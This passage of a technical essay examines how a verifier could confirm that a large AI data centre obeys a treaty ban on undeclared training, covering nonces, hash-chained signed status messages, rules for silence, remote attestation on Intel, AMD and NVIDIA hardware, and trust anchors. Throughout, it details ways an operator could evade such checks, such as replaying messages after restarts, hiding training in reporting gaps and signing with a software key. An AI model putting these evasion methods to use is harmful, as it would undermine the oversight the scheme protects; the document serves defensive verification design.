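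The marker may be a time, a rising number or an arbitrary value. Only an unpredictable value prevents a device from signing messages in advance, because future times and numbers are easy to work out. Birkholz and colleagues warn that if the period each marker covers is too long, a device can produce good evidence while in a good state and release it later. If the period is too short, messages from distant sites arrive too late. For slow connections, they suggest accepting both the current and the previous marker. With ten-minute periods, a message could then be up to 20 minutes old.

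An attacker can also interfere with markers in transit. RFC 9334 lists tampering, replay, dropping, delay and reordering, and finds that a suitable transport can reveal all of these except delay. At the example site, an operator gains little by delaying markers sent to its own device, because the old markers make its messages look older than they are. It would gain more by delaying markers sent to the verifier, which might then accept a message from an earlier period as current. The verifier should therefore receive markers over a route that the operator does not control.

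Whoever runs the service that publishes the random values knows them before anyone else. If the data center operator's own government ran it, the operator could get next week's values and sign messages in advance. Two rival states could solve this by each publishing random values and requiring every message to contain a value from both. The device can only have signed after both values existed, so one honest source is enough to show that the message is recent.

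A public random value in a message shows the earliest time the message could have been signed, but not the latest. A message with Tuesday's 14:20 value could have been signed at 14:21 that day or the following month. The latest possible time has to come from another source, such as the verifier's record of when it received the message. Other treaty members may not trust that record, so an independent time-stamping service could sign the message's hash together with the time of receipt.

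### Three patterns for exchanging messages

The Internet Engineering Task Force is close to finishing *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026), which describes three patterns for exchanging these values and messages. The version of 28 October 2026 is in the working group's last round of comments. It uses "handle" for any value from outside, whether a nonce or an epoch marker, that a device includes in its evidence to show that the evidence is recent.

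**Challenge and response.** The verifier sends a nonce and can also specify which keys should sign and which facts the device should report. The device signs the nonce together with its answers. The example site uses this pattern.

In the **one-way** method, a trusted third party sends signed timestamps to both the device and the verifier. The device includes the latest timestamp in its messages, which it sends without waiting for a request. Old and new timestamps can be in use at the same time, so the draft calls for expiry times and grace periods. A verifier that misses a timestamp cannot finish checking the messages that contain it until it receives that timestamp.

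**Streaming.** The verifier supplies a handle when it subscribes to the device's reports. The device then keeps sending messages, either directly or through a broker that forwards them to all subscribers. To change the handle, the verifier subscribes again. If it did this only once a day, the operator could have the whole day's messages signed in the first minute, so the handle needs to change as often as messages are sent.

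In the one-way and streaming patterns, a device may send a full report once and afterwards only the changes. Birkholz and colleagues require the device to include every change it has detected since the last report, even if the value has since changed back. Without this rule, an operator could load a forbidden program at 14:11, remove it at 14:19 and truthfully report approved software at 14:20.

Challenge and response suits a site with a good connection, and it uses very little traffic, with a whole day's nonces totaling 4.6 kilobytes. The one-way pattern is better for a site with a poor connection, or one whose host state will not let a foreign verifier send requests into its network. Such a site could pick up public random values with a receive-only antenna and send its messages out through a one-way link.

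*Epoch Markers* describes another option for slow links, where devices receive a list of future values and use them one after another. This may work if the owner is honest, but an operator with the list could sign messages in advance.

Long interruptions weaken the one-way pattern in a similar way. Suppose a site loses its outgoing link for six hours and then delivers 36 messages, each with the right public value for its time. The operator may have withheld all 36 values from the device during a forbidden run, removed the evidence, and then had the device sign 36 clean reports within a minute. The random values only rule out signing before their release, so they would not expose this delay. A device with its own reliable timer could refuse to sign more than one message every ten minutes, or report the time since the last one. Without either safeguard, the verifier should treat such a backlog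 as weak evidence about those six hours.

### MITRE's draft and the restart problem

The draft framework by Spina and colleagues divides the work of producing and using each message among six roles.

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Target machine | Runs the workload inside a trusted execution environment |
| Measurement data gatherer | Collects evidence about the target from inside that environment |
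| Reference data gatherer | Fetches the expected values from software and hardware suppliers |
| Appraiser | Compares evidence with expected values and decides on pass, alert or fail |
| Publisher | Signs the result and sends it out |
| Enterprise validator | Receives the result and acts on it |

Spina and colleagues move the comparison from the verifier to the site by placing the appraiser inside the protected environment or right next to it, so raw evidence, such as the layout of the system's memory, never leaves the site. This arrangement also saves bandwidth, since a check of the operating system's core may cover gigabytes of memory.

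A treaty partner has to accept the verdict of the appraiser, a program that runs in the suspect's building. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an appraiser with tampered settings could sign false passes "with full authority", and recommend including a hash of those settings in the evidence.

The publisher's signature covers the target's identity, its status, a 64-bit counter and a timestamp. The draft calls the counter an "epoch ID", although in RFC 9334 that term means a value that a central service broadcasts. The validator can add a nonce when it requests the status, but scheduled messages do not need one. MITRE's companion document, *Threat Model* (2026), describes nonces as the preferred defense against replay but relies on sequence numbers for messages that the publisher sends unprompted. Without a nonce, an operator that can set the clock could sign such messages in advance.

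The four fields also have a weakness when a machine restarts. A restart sets the counter back, while the signing key changes only when the publisher restarts. If the publisher runs separately and stays on, the following can happen:

1. On Monday, the target starts up and the publisher signs messages 1 to 144, all of them passes.
2. On Tuesday at 14:00, the operator restarts the target, and the counter goes back to the beginning.
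3. At 14:10, the target passes a full check, and the publisher sends a new message 1.
4. The operator starts the forbidden run. At 14:20, it holds back the true message 2 and sends Monday's message 2 instead.

Monday's message has a valid signature, the right target and a counter higher than the last one. Only the timestamp shows that it is old, so the defense again depends on a clock that the operator may be able to set. The draft requires the validator to drop its earlier trust after a restart and demand a complete new check, but none of the four signed fields links a message to that check.

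After each restart, the verifier picks a new random value, called a session identifier, and the device includes it in every message until the next restart. A message from before the restart can't contain the new value, so the verifier can tell that it is old.

### A complete message for the example site

The following format starts from MITRE's four fields and adds what the attacks above require. It assumes that the last restart was at midnight.

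| Field | Bytes | Content at 14:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Type and version | 4 | "AI site status message, version 1" |
| Device | 32 | Hash of the device's public keys |
| Rule | 32 | Hash of the agreed text that bans undeclared training |
| Session | 32 | Random value that the verifier chose at midnight |
| Counter | 8 | 86, for the 86th message since the one that opened the session |
| Nonce | 32 | Random value that the verifier sent at 14:19:50 |
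| Public value | 32 | Hash of the latest random values from both states |
| Previous message | 32 | Hash of the 14:10 message |
| Signing time | 8 | 14:19:58 by the device's clock |
| Age of oldest reading | 4 | 40 seconds |
| Status | 1 | Compliant |
| Measurements | 32 | Hash of the combined report from all devices at the site |
| Approved list | 32 | Hash of the list of approved software that the device used |
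| Changes | 32 | Hash of the log of all changes since 14:10 |
| Signature schemes | 2 | ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA, both required |

The text is 315 bytes long, much shorter than the two signatures. The combined report and the log of changes accompany the message, and the verifier checks them against their hashes. The nonce shows the verifier that the message is recent. The public value shows this to other treaty members, who cannot check when the verifier sent its nonce.

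Each message contains the hash of the previous one, which links the messages into a chain. If someone changes the 14:10 message, its hash no longer matches the value in the 14:20 message, so they would have to change and re-sign every later message too. Even an operator that stole the signing key could not do this unnoticed, because the verifier already has the later messages. The hash covers the signed text but not the signature, so nobody can break the chain by turning a signature into another valid one.

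The chain shows which message belongs in a gap, whereas a counter shows only that a message is missing. If the verifier loses the messages from 11:00 to 12:00, it can get copies from anyone, including the operator, and check them against the chain. The chain also makes it easy for treaty members to compare records. If five members hold the same 32-byte hash for the newest message, they have the same history.

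The chain should continue across restarts, so the first message after a restart should contain the hash of the last message before it. The operator might cut the power after the device signs an incriminating report but before it sends it. The next message would then contain the hash of a report that the verifier never received, and the verifier could demand that report.

A chain still needs the nonce, because the device can compute a week of linked messages in advance as easily as a week of separate ones. The operator can also hold back the newest messages without breaking any link.

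Spina and colleagues go further by proposing to record results in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Any difference between the log and the publisher's messages would prove that the publisher had lied. Treaty members could log only the hashes. If someone independent kept the log, each entry would also prove that the message existed by the time it was logged.

### How the verifier checks a message

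For each device, the verifier stores the public keys, the session identifier, the last counter, the hash of the last accepted message, and the current nonce with the time it was sent. When a message arrives, it takes these steps:

1. Check the length, type and version. If any is wrong, discard the message.
2. Check both signatures with the stored public keys. If either fails, discard the message.
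3. Compare the nonce with the current one. If they differ, discard the message as old. If more than 30 seconds have passed since the nonce went out, record the message as late.
4. Compare the session identifier. If it differs, stop and require a new session.
5. Compare the counter with the last one plus one. If it is higher, request the missing messages before going on. If it is lower, raise an alarm.
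6. Compare the hash of the previous message with the stored hash. If they differ, raise an alarm.
7. Add the reply time to the age of the oldest reading. If the total is over two minutes, treat the readings as out of date.
8. Check the rule, the approved list, the measurements, the changes and the status against the agreed policy.
9. Store the new counter and hash, delete the nonce, and record the time of arrival.

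Step 5 is stricter than MITRE's rule, which only requires each counter to be higher than the last. Under that rule, the operator could drop message 502 and continue with 503.

A failure in the first two steps is not evidence against the device, because anyone on the network could have sent the faulty message. The rule for silence still applies if the expected message does not arrive in time. A low counter in step 5 is much more serious, because the message contains the current nonce and so cannot be a replay. Someone must have set the device's memory back or be using a copy of its key. A wrong hash in step 6 suggests the same, since a device that works properly keeps only one history.

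The verifier changes its stored values only in the last step. If it deleted the nonce as soon as any message arrived, the operator could send junk at 14:19:55 and then blame the verifier for refusing the real message. The technical office should include the nonce when it passes its verdict to the treaty body, so that no one can present Monday's verdict as Tuesday's. Birkholz and colleagues require each result to stay tied to its handle, which here is the nonce.

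With a fixed schedule, the operator knows that no check will happen between 14:20 and 14:30 and could run a forbidden program then. The log of changes covers this time only if the device detects every change. The verifier can also send nonces at unexpected moments, and Spina and colleagues recommend that devices support such checks on demand. If the verifier made 144 checks a day at random times and a forbidden program ran 1% of the time, at least one check would coincide with it on about three days in four. If the program ran 10% of the time, the chance that every check in a day would miss it would be about one in four million. These figures assume that the operator cannot hide the program in the seconds between the nonce's arrival and the device's next reading. The device should therefore take new readings as soon as the nonce arrives, without relying on any software that the operator controls.

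## What a missing message means

All nine checks begin when a message arrives, but the operator runs the network that carries the messages and can block them. If the device reports unknown software at 14:20, the operator can discard that report, even though it cannot change the report into one that would pass the checks.

If the verifier ignored silence, an operator would send its good reports and discard its bad ones. Silence therefore has to carry about the same penalty as a bad report. An operator with a good report then has a strong incentive to send it, so a long silence suggests either a bad report or a fault.

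The chain of hashes would expose even a single discarded message. To hide a bad report permanently, the operator therefore has to keep the device silent from then on, or say that it broke.

### MITRE's rules for silence

Spina and colleagues call their rule a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. If a machine stops sending evidence, the publisher, which signs and sends the results, issues a signed "fail" for that machine. If the publisher itself stops sending results, the verifier treats the machine as untrusted without waiting for an explanation. At the example site, the signing device's next report would show that a server had stopped answering, but if the signing device itself stopped reporting, the whole site would be in doubt.

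The draft recommends a reporting window, the longest silence the verifier accepts, of twice the reporting interval. The window is two minutes at the draft's default interval of 60 seconds, and 20 minutes at the example site. If the site's last good message came at 14:10, the verifier tolerates a missing message at 14:20 but withdraws its trust if it still has nothing at 14:30.

A "fail" also cancels every statement of compliance that the verifier holds for the machine, even unexpired ones. The draft recommends setting up a replacement from scratch instead of repairing the failed machine. A cloud customer can do that in minutes, but the operator of 100,000 chips would lose far more working time.

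The draft's public log is meant to catch a publisher that lies, for example by holding back a "fail" or by telling one treaty member that a site passed and another that it failed. It also protects an honest operator if the verifier denies having received a message. But at the example site, entries would reach the log over the operator's network. If the operator blocks everything, the log has the same gap as the verifier's records, and the verifier can rely only on the rule for silence.

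### How often honest sites fall silent

Suppose that each message gets lost with probability p, independently of the others, and that the verifier raises an alarm after k misses in a row. If messages are due at intervals of T, then:

false alarms per site per year ≈ (year / T) × pᵏ

The expected number of false alarms a year is the number of messages sent, each of which could start a run of misses, multiplied by the chance that k particular messages all get lost. At ten-minute intervals there are 52,560 messages a year. With a loss probability of p = 0.001 and an alarm after k = 2 misses in a row, that gives about 0.05 false alarms a year, or one every 19 years.

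| Interval | Misses that raise an alarm | Reporting window | False alarms per site per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 10 minutes | 53 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 20 minutes | 0.05 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 30 minutes | 0.00005 |
| 1 minute | 2 | 2 minutes | 0.5 |
| 1 minute | 3 | 3 minutes | 0.0005 |

This formula underestimates the risk of false alarms because a single fault in a real network can block many messages in a row. When an excavator cuts a cable, for example, every message is lost until someone repairs it. With one message a minute and a 20-minute window, an alarm takes 20 misses in a row, and the formula puts the probability of that at 10⁻⁶⁰.

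Suppose instead that the site still loses one message in a thousand, but in outages that last ten messages on average. After each lost message, the next one has a 90% chance of being lost too. The 53 lost messages a year come in about five outages, and 4.7 of these last at least two messages, so each of those causes a false alarm. That is about 90 times as many false alarms as the formula predicts. To get back to 0.05 false alarms a year, the verifier would have to wait for 45 misses in a row, or seven and a half hours.

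Outages can also hit several sites together, and then it is hard to tell a shared fault from a decision to stop sending. On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a military test site in northern Russia caused a spike in radiation. Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles then stopped sending data to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. Finnegan (2019), in *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*, reported that two stopped on August 10 and two more on August 13. By August 23, five had stopped, according to Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* The station operators blamed "communication and network issues".

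*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to go quiet independently within days of each other. This rules out five independent failures, but not a single fault in a network that the stations share, which is roughly what the operators claimed. The timing is stronger evidence against the operators, because the stations went quiet just after a nearby accident that Russia had reasons to hide.

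Two of the stations later resumed and filled in some of the missing data. Russia's deputy foreign minister said that sending data was voluntary. Finnegan reports that the CTBTO agreed it was not binding, in part because the treaty is not fully in force. An AI agreement would need to make sending the messages mandatory, so that an unexplained missing message is a breach whatever the cause.

Individual chips often go silent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 AI chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, the example site would replace 450 chips a year, more than one a day. Raising an alarm for each would be pointless, but the verifier should still account for the old chips. If the operator secretly repaired a year's worth and ran them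 elsewhere at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take seven years. If the operator exaggerated its failure rate tenfold, it could divert ten times as many chips and finish the run in under nine months.

### What fits into a gap

The reporting window limits how much the operator can compute unseen. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the site's 100,000 chips can do at most 1.2 × 10²³ operations in 20 minutes. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the chips about 11.6 days, so the operator would need about 833 of these 20-minute gaps.

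An operator can spread training over many gaps, because the software can save its state and resume later. Under a rule that counts only consecutive misses, the operator could drop every second message all year without raising an alarm. If each dropped message hid ten minutes of work, the hidden work would add up to 182 days, enough for 15 runs of 10²⁶ operations.

The verifier therefore also needs a limit on the yearly total. If losses were independent, an honest site would lose about 53 messages a year and almost never more than 80. Hiding work in 80 intervals would give a site 13 hours, or about 5% of the forbidden run. With clustered outages, the total varies more from year to year, so a limit of 200 might be fairer, and it would still keep hidden work to 12% of the run.

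These limits work for large training runs, but smaller violations fit into a single gap. Twenty minutes may be enough to copy a model onto a disk or to remove a server from its rack.

### Violations that come and go between measurements

A device can keep measuring itself while its connection is down. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes a scheme in which small unattended devices, such as sensors, measure themselves on a schedule and store the results until a verifier collects them. Each record contains the time, a hash of the device's memory and a tag computed from both with a secret key.

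The device can keep its records in unprotected memory. Malware could delete or change them, but it cannot make valid new ones without the key. Carpent and colleagues therefore call missing or altered records "self-incriminating". The rule for silence rests on the same reasoning. At the example site, the verifier could use these records to tell a failed connection from a failed device. After a six-hour cable fault, it could ask for 36 stored records and treat any gap in them as more serious than the fault. A year of messages with both signatures would take up less than 700 megabytes.

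The scheme assumes that software cannot read the key, interrupt a measurement or change the clock. If malware could change the clock, it could delete the record of a measurement that caught it, set the clock back, and have the device measure clean memory for the same time slot. The scheme's guarantee does not cover physical attacks on the clock.

Carpent and colleagues built the scheme on two kinds of hardware. On a simple microcontroller, it needed about 13% more registers and 14% more logic than the unmodified chip, and measuring 10 kilobytes of memory took about seven seconds at 8 MHz. On a 1 GHz board, measuring 10 megabytes took 286 milliseconds, while collecting stored records took only 0.015 milliseconds. Measuring time grows in proportion to the amount of memory, so at the faster board's speed, a server with a terabyte would take about eight hours. Server processors are much faster,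 but a data center would probably still have to measure selected programs instead of all its memory.

Malware that arrives just after one measurement and erases itself before the next leaves every record present and correct, so no rule about missing messages can catch it. Carpent and colleagues suggest measuring at irregular intervals, which the device derives from its secret key so that malware cannot predict them. They also consider letting a busy device postpone a measurement, but malware could exploit this exception, so the verifier would need outside information to judge whether each delay was justified. An operator that asks to skip checks during urgent work would pose the same problem.

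Measuring more often would help, but it takes a lot of processor time. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives an example of malware that needs a million processor cycles to arrive, act and leave. Measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million cycles. To catch all such malware, the device would have to start each new measurement within a million cycles of finishing the last, which would use almost 80% of its processor time.

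Their alternative is a small circuit that watches the program memory and records the time of the last change in a place that no software can write to. Erasing a program also counts as a change, so malware cannot remove itself without updating the record. A version for devices without a clock stores the verifier's latest challenge instead of the time. Either way, one measurement covers the whole period since the last change. *CASU* (2022), a related design, blocks any change the verifier has not authorized.

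Both designs are for tiny devices whose software rarely changes. Servers in a data center load new programs all day, so the verifier would learn little from the time of the last change, which would nearly always be recent. The example site's log of changes is more useful, provided it is kept by hardware that the operator's software can't reach. *CASU*'s approach would give the verifier a veto over every software update, which few companies would accept.

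### A heartbeat that shuts out absent devices

While a device is silent, an operator could also open it and extract its key. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) assumes that this takes time and that the device is offline throughout. Its protocol permanently shuts out any device that has been offline too long.

In each period, a leader device creates a new random key, called the heartbeat, and the devices pass it on to their neighbors. A device must prove that it has the current heartbeat to receive the next one, so a device that misses a whole period cannot receive the next one. It also cannot take part in later checks, because all messages between devices are encrypted with the current heartbeat.

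The period must be at most half as long as the fastest physical attack, because a device can hold the heartbeats for two periods at once. Suppose periods last ten minutes and an attacker takes a device offline at 14:05. The device may hold the heartbeats for 14:00 to 14:10 and for 14:10 to 14:20. If the attack takes at least 20 minutes, the attacker gets them at 14:25 at the earliest, after both have expired.

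Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer timed the cryptography on cheap 80 MHz microcontrollers and simulated large networks. A heartbeat reached 500,000 devices with fixed connections in less than 2.3 seconds. Each device exchanged 104 bytes per period in one typical layout. A check of the whole network took under two seconds, but a report that identified each healthy device took about two and a half minutes.

False alarms were common when the devices moved around. With 60 devices and periods of two and a half minutes, the first missed heartbeat from a healthy device came after 2.4 days on average, usually because the device had moved out of range. In a denser network, it came after 65 days. Data center chips stay connected by cable, so this problem would mostly disappear. However, the verifier would have to admit a replacement for each of the 450 chips that fail every year.

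The protocol also needs at least one intact device to detect a physical attack, and more than half must be intact to identify the tampered ones. An outside attacker would struggle to capture most of a large network, but the operator of a data center has all its devices in one building. The verifier would need to run the leader itself, or keep it in a sealed box at the site.

### Does tampering take time offline?

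Physical attacks typically take hours to weeks in a specialized laboratory, according to Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer. That is much longer than the example site's 20-minute window, so a straightforward attack on the signing device would stop its messages long enough to be noticed.

The assumption is weaker in a data center, where the attacker owns the building. A state could practice and do the slow preparation on copies of the device, as Cankaya's worst case allows. The real device would then have to go silent only for the last steps. Some attacks may need no silence at all, for example if the operator can measure a device's power use while it runs. The operator could also tamper with hardware before the verifier first registers it, or during a repair that everyone knows about.

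A short silence therefore does not show that a device is intact. A long silence is good reason to inspect the device before trusting it again, even if the operator has a believable excuse. The verifier could require the manufacturer or an inspector to check the device's seals after any silence longer than the window.

Cameras could show what happened while messages were missing. Baker and colleagues suggest watching both the AI chips and the verification equipment with tamper-evident cameras like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. Data centers already have security cameras, but international inspectors would more likely install their own, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could replace a live feed with AI-generated video. They recommend placing each camera in view of another, and possibly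 adding laser scanners, so that a forger would have to fool several systems at once. The cameras should also store their recordings internally, because the fault that stops the messages may also cut off the video feed.

### From a query to a sanction

Most silences will be harmless. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the operator goes silent for many hours to hide a violation. With 4.7 false alarms a year, only about one in 500 silences that reach 20 minutes would be hiding a violation. Harmless outages of six hours or more would happen only 0.13 times a year, so a silence that long would have about a 7% chance of hiding a violation. The response should therefore start with a step that takes little effort and become more severe as the silence continues.

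Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar order for checking that exported AI chips stay where they should. Automatic location signals come first, then video checks, then site visits if something looks wrong. They also suggest randomly asking owners to deliver a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office within, for example, 24 to 48 hours. A missed deadline would lead to an investigation, not directly to a penalty.

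For the example site, the steps could be as follows. The false alarms assume outages that last 100 minutes on average.

| Time since last message | Verifier's response | Most the site could compute | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Send a new nonce and ask again | 6 × 10²² operations | 5.3 |
| 20 minutes | Withdraw trust, switch to a backup channel and ask for an explanation | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4.7 |
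| 6 hours | Direct a live video tour and send inspectors | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.13 |
| 48 hours | If inspectors cannot get in, demand that the site power off | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Close to 0 |

Even after 48 hours, the site could have done only 17% of a run of 10²⁶ operations. The last figure in the table is probably too optimistic, because storms and earthquakes can cause much longer outages than this simple model predicts.

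A backup channel helps only if it fails for different reasons than the main one. Two cables in the same trench are little better than one. A satellite link with its own battery would survive both a cut cable and a power failure, although the operator could still cover the antenna.

During the video tour, the verifier should choose where the camera goes and ask for things that nobody could have prepared, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. Inspectors also need to check that the equipment works. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount, the men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers with copied labels and serial numbers. An inspector at the example site could test the signing device by sending it a fresh nonce and checking the reply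 on the spot.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides a model for the final step. If the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance that AI hardware is not being used for prohibited work, the hardware must be powered off, even without proof of a violation. Inspectors or other approved methods must then confirm that it stays off. Such a rule would clearly apply to a site that stays silent and keeps inspectors out.

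### When someone else cuts the line

A rival state or a saboteur could cut the cables of an honest site and make it look guilty. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer accept that nobody can stop a physically present attacker from jamming signals or cutting wires. They don't count such attacks against the security of their protocol, because the attacks cannot make a compromised network look healthy. Spina and colleagues likewise leave attacks on availability out of their draft. Leaving them out is reasonable for a company that watches its own devices, where a false alarm only leads to a repair visit, but a false accusation between states could end the agreement.

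The verifier could also cause a silence, by withholding nonces or denying that messages arrived. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a related danger for chips that restrict themselves when they cannot confirm their location with a trusted server. Whoever controls the server could effectively shut down a chip by refusing to answer it. The paper suggests hiding each chip's identity from the server and letting chips use servers run by several states. For status messages, several treaty members could issue nonces, and each could sign a receipt for every message. An operator that got no receipt from one member could then show that the others had received the message on time.

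A power cut is easier to deal with than a cut cable, because chips without power cannot train anything. If the signing device had a battery, a backup link and a trusted power meter, it could report that the site was drawing no electricity. The meter would also have to cover the site's own generators.

An operator could cut its own cable and blame a saboteur, but the verifier does not need to settle who cut it before acting. It can withdraw trust because it has no evidence of compliance, without accusing anyone, and ask the operator to admit inspectors. They can carry a nonce into the building and bring out the signed reply, along with the records the device stored during the silence. An honest operator can therefore clear itself even if every link is down. If a war or blockade keeps the inspectors away, however, an honest operator has no way to clear itself, and a dishonest one could use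 the same excuse for as long as it lasts.

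## How hardware vouches for the signing key

If the operator had created a key pair on a laptop before the scheme began and given the verifier the public key, the laptop could pass all nine of the verifier's checks. It could sign each nonce in time, increment the counter, chain the hashes, copy the approved measurements into every message and report compliance, while the real signing device went unused.

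The verifier therefore needs evidence of which device holds the secret key and which software uses it. A genuine device with altered software would be no better than the laptop, because the software decides what to sign. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes the same gap in ordinary internet connections, where a server proves that it has a private key but not where the key is stored. The draft calls for fresh evidence that a particular security module generated the key, stores it and protects it against export.

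### From the factory to the first message

At the example site, remote attestation could provide this evidence as follows:

1. At the factory, the maker gives the signing device's processor a secret key of its own, which software cannot read.
2. The maker signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. When the device starts, permanent code in the chip hashes the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware hashes the next piece, and so on up to the program that will sign the status messages.
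4. The status program generates its own signing keys in protected memory.
5. The program requests a report from the hardware. The hardware uses its built-in key to sign the recorded hashes together with 64 bytes that the program supplies. These 64 bytes hold the hash of the new public keys and a nonce from the verifier, at 32 bytes each.
6. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the recorded hashes with reference values, which are the hashes that the approved software should have.
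7. If everything matches, the verifier stores the new public keys and uses them to check status messages until the device restarts.

The hardware keeps the hashes from step 3 in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. Recording a component c changes the register's value r as follows, where ‖ means joining two strings:

r ← H(r ‖ H(c))

The final value depends on every component and on their order. If the operator alters the second piece of firmware, that firmware controls everything that starts after it. But its hash is already in the register, and no later entry can feasibly bring the register back to the approved value.

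The hardware signs the 64 bytes in step 5 without checking what they mean. If the status program let the operator choose them, the operator could insert the hash of the laptop's public key, and the report would still look valid. The verifier therefore has to read the program's source code and confirm that the program generates its own keys, never exports them, and puts nothing else in those bytes. The verifier should also compile the program independently to confirm that the approved hash belongs to the code it read.

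A report also contains the firmware's version and whether debugging is on. Spina and colleagues want the verifier to set a minimum version, so that an operator can't go back to firmware with a known flaw. Debugging has to be off, since it may let the server's owner read protected memory and copy the key. Their draft has no warning level for these hardware checks, so a single failure ends trust at once.

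The evidence describes the device only at the moment of the report. If the program keeps its keys only in protected memory, a restart destroys them and forces a new attestation. Changes between restarts are harder to cover, and Mihalcea and colleagues know of no current system that guarantees that later configuration changes follow a policy the verifier accepts.

### Server processors from Intel and AMD

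The status program could run on an ordinary server processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The server's owner can start and stop the virtual machine but should not be able to read its memory.

On an AMD chip, a small separate security processor signs the report. Its signing key depends on a secret in the chip and on the firmware version, so a chip with old firmware cannot produce a valid signature for a newer version. A chain of certificates connects this key to a root key that AMD publishes.

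An Intel processor first makes a report with a MAC tag, which only the same processor can check. A small Intel program called the quoting enclave checks the tag and signs the report with a key whose signatures outsiders can verify. Certificates connect that key to Intel's root. The verifier therefore relies on the quoting enclave as well as on Intel's circuits.

The two systems also differ in what they measure. TDX has four registers that the virtual machine can add measurements to while it runs. An SEV-SNP report covers only what was in the virtual machine when it started, so another protected component, usually a simulated security chip, has to record programs that start later.

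### Adding the AI chips

AI training mostly uses graphics processing units, or GPUs, which have their own built-in keys. Spina and colleagues want a separate report from every GPU in addition to the processor's report. If one of the eight GPUs in a server fails its check, the whole server fails. With each GPU reporting every ten minutes, the example site's 12,500 servers would produce 14.4 million GPU reports a day, which the signing device would have to check at the site.

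To connect the reports, Spina and colleagues have the GPU sign a nonce that the verifier can recompute from the values behind the processor's nonce. For the status program, it could be:

GPU nonce = H(verifier's nonce ‖ hash of the status keys)

If the processor and GPU must sign the same fresh nonce, an old GPU report cannot be paired with a new processor report. However, a genuine GPU in another building could also sign that nonce, so matching reports show that both chips answered the same request, but not that they are in the same server.

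NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service describes a cloud service that compares a GPU's evidence with reference values and issues a signed token with the result. NVIDIA labels this route "Most Secure" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. That may be right for a customer who worries that hackers have altered its own computers, but a treaty partner may prefer to do the checking itself. This is at least partly possible with NVIDIA's command-line tool, which, according to its *Introduction*, accepts a nonce and a file of GPU evidence and checks locally by default. A verifier could send a nonce to the site, receive the signed evidence and examine it in its own office, although the reference values and certificate status would normally still come from NVIDIA.

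Intel offers a service that covers both kinds of chip. It checks the TDX report itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and puts NVIDIA's token inside its own. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Under a strict rule for missing messages, a fault at NVIDIA could make every site that depends on Intel's service look suspicious at the same time.

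### Whom the verifier has to trust

Spina and colleagues classify these chains by their trust anchor, meaning the parties on whose word the evidence finally rests.

| Trust anchor | What the verifier receives | Whom it must trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooted in silicon | The hardware's report and the maker's certificates | The chip maker | An AMD or Intel report that the verifier checks itself |
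| Mediated by the cloud provider | A token from the provider, which has done part of the checking | The chip maker and the provider | A cloud company's own attestation service |
| Mediated by the vendor's service | A token from a service that the chip maker runs | The chip maker, both as manufacturer and as operator of the service | NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service |

One server can use several anchors, such as a silicon-rooted report for its processor and a token from NVIDIA's service for its GPUs. Spina and colleagues require the site to disclose which anchor supports each piece of evidence. They decline to rank the three anchors, because different customers can reasonably trust different companies.

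For a treaty between rivals, evidence that passes through the cloud provider seems weakest, because the provider may be the party under suspicion. A vendor's service is better, but the vendor could wrongly approve a single machine for a short time, and the verifier would have only a token. The vendor also learns which machines the verifier checks and when, a leak that Mihalcea and colleagues warn about for any outside checker. Silicon-rooted evidence seems strongest, because the verifier checks the signed reports itself and keeps them to compare later with what inspectors find.

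Even evidence rooted in silicon depends on the chip maker's honesty. Suppose China checks a site in the United States that uses American chips. The US government could order the chip maker to certify a key that exists only in software. The operator could then use a laptop to sign invented measurements under a valid certificate, and nothing in the messages would show the Chinese verifier that no real chip was involved.

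If the United States checks a site in China with the same chips, the verifier can trust the maker, but the operator may not. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned NVIDIA about "serious security issues" with its H20 chips. The regulator alleged that the company's chips could track their location and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). An operator with that fear will not want the same company to add more reporting functions.

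The two states could each supply a signing device and require both to sign every message, so that each state relies on its own device for the signature. Chip makers could also publish every certificate they issue in a public log, where inspectors could look for certificates that match no chip they have seen. These measures do not make the GPUs independent of their makers. If a maker has built a GPU to report false measurements, even a signing device from the verifier's own country will sign them.

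### When another machine answers

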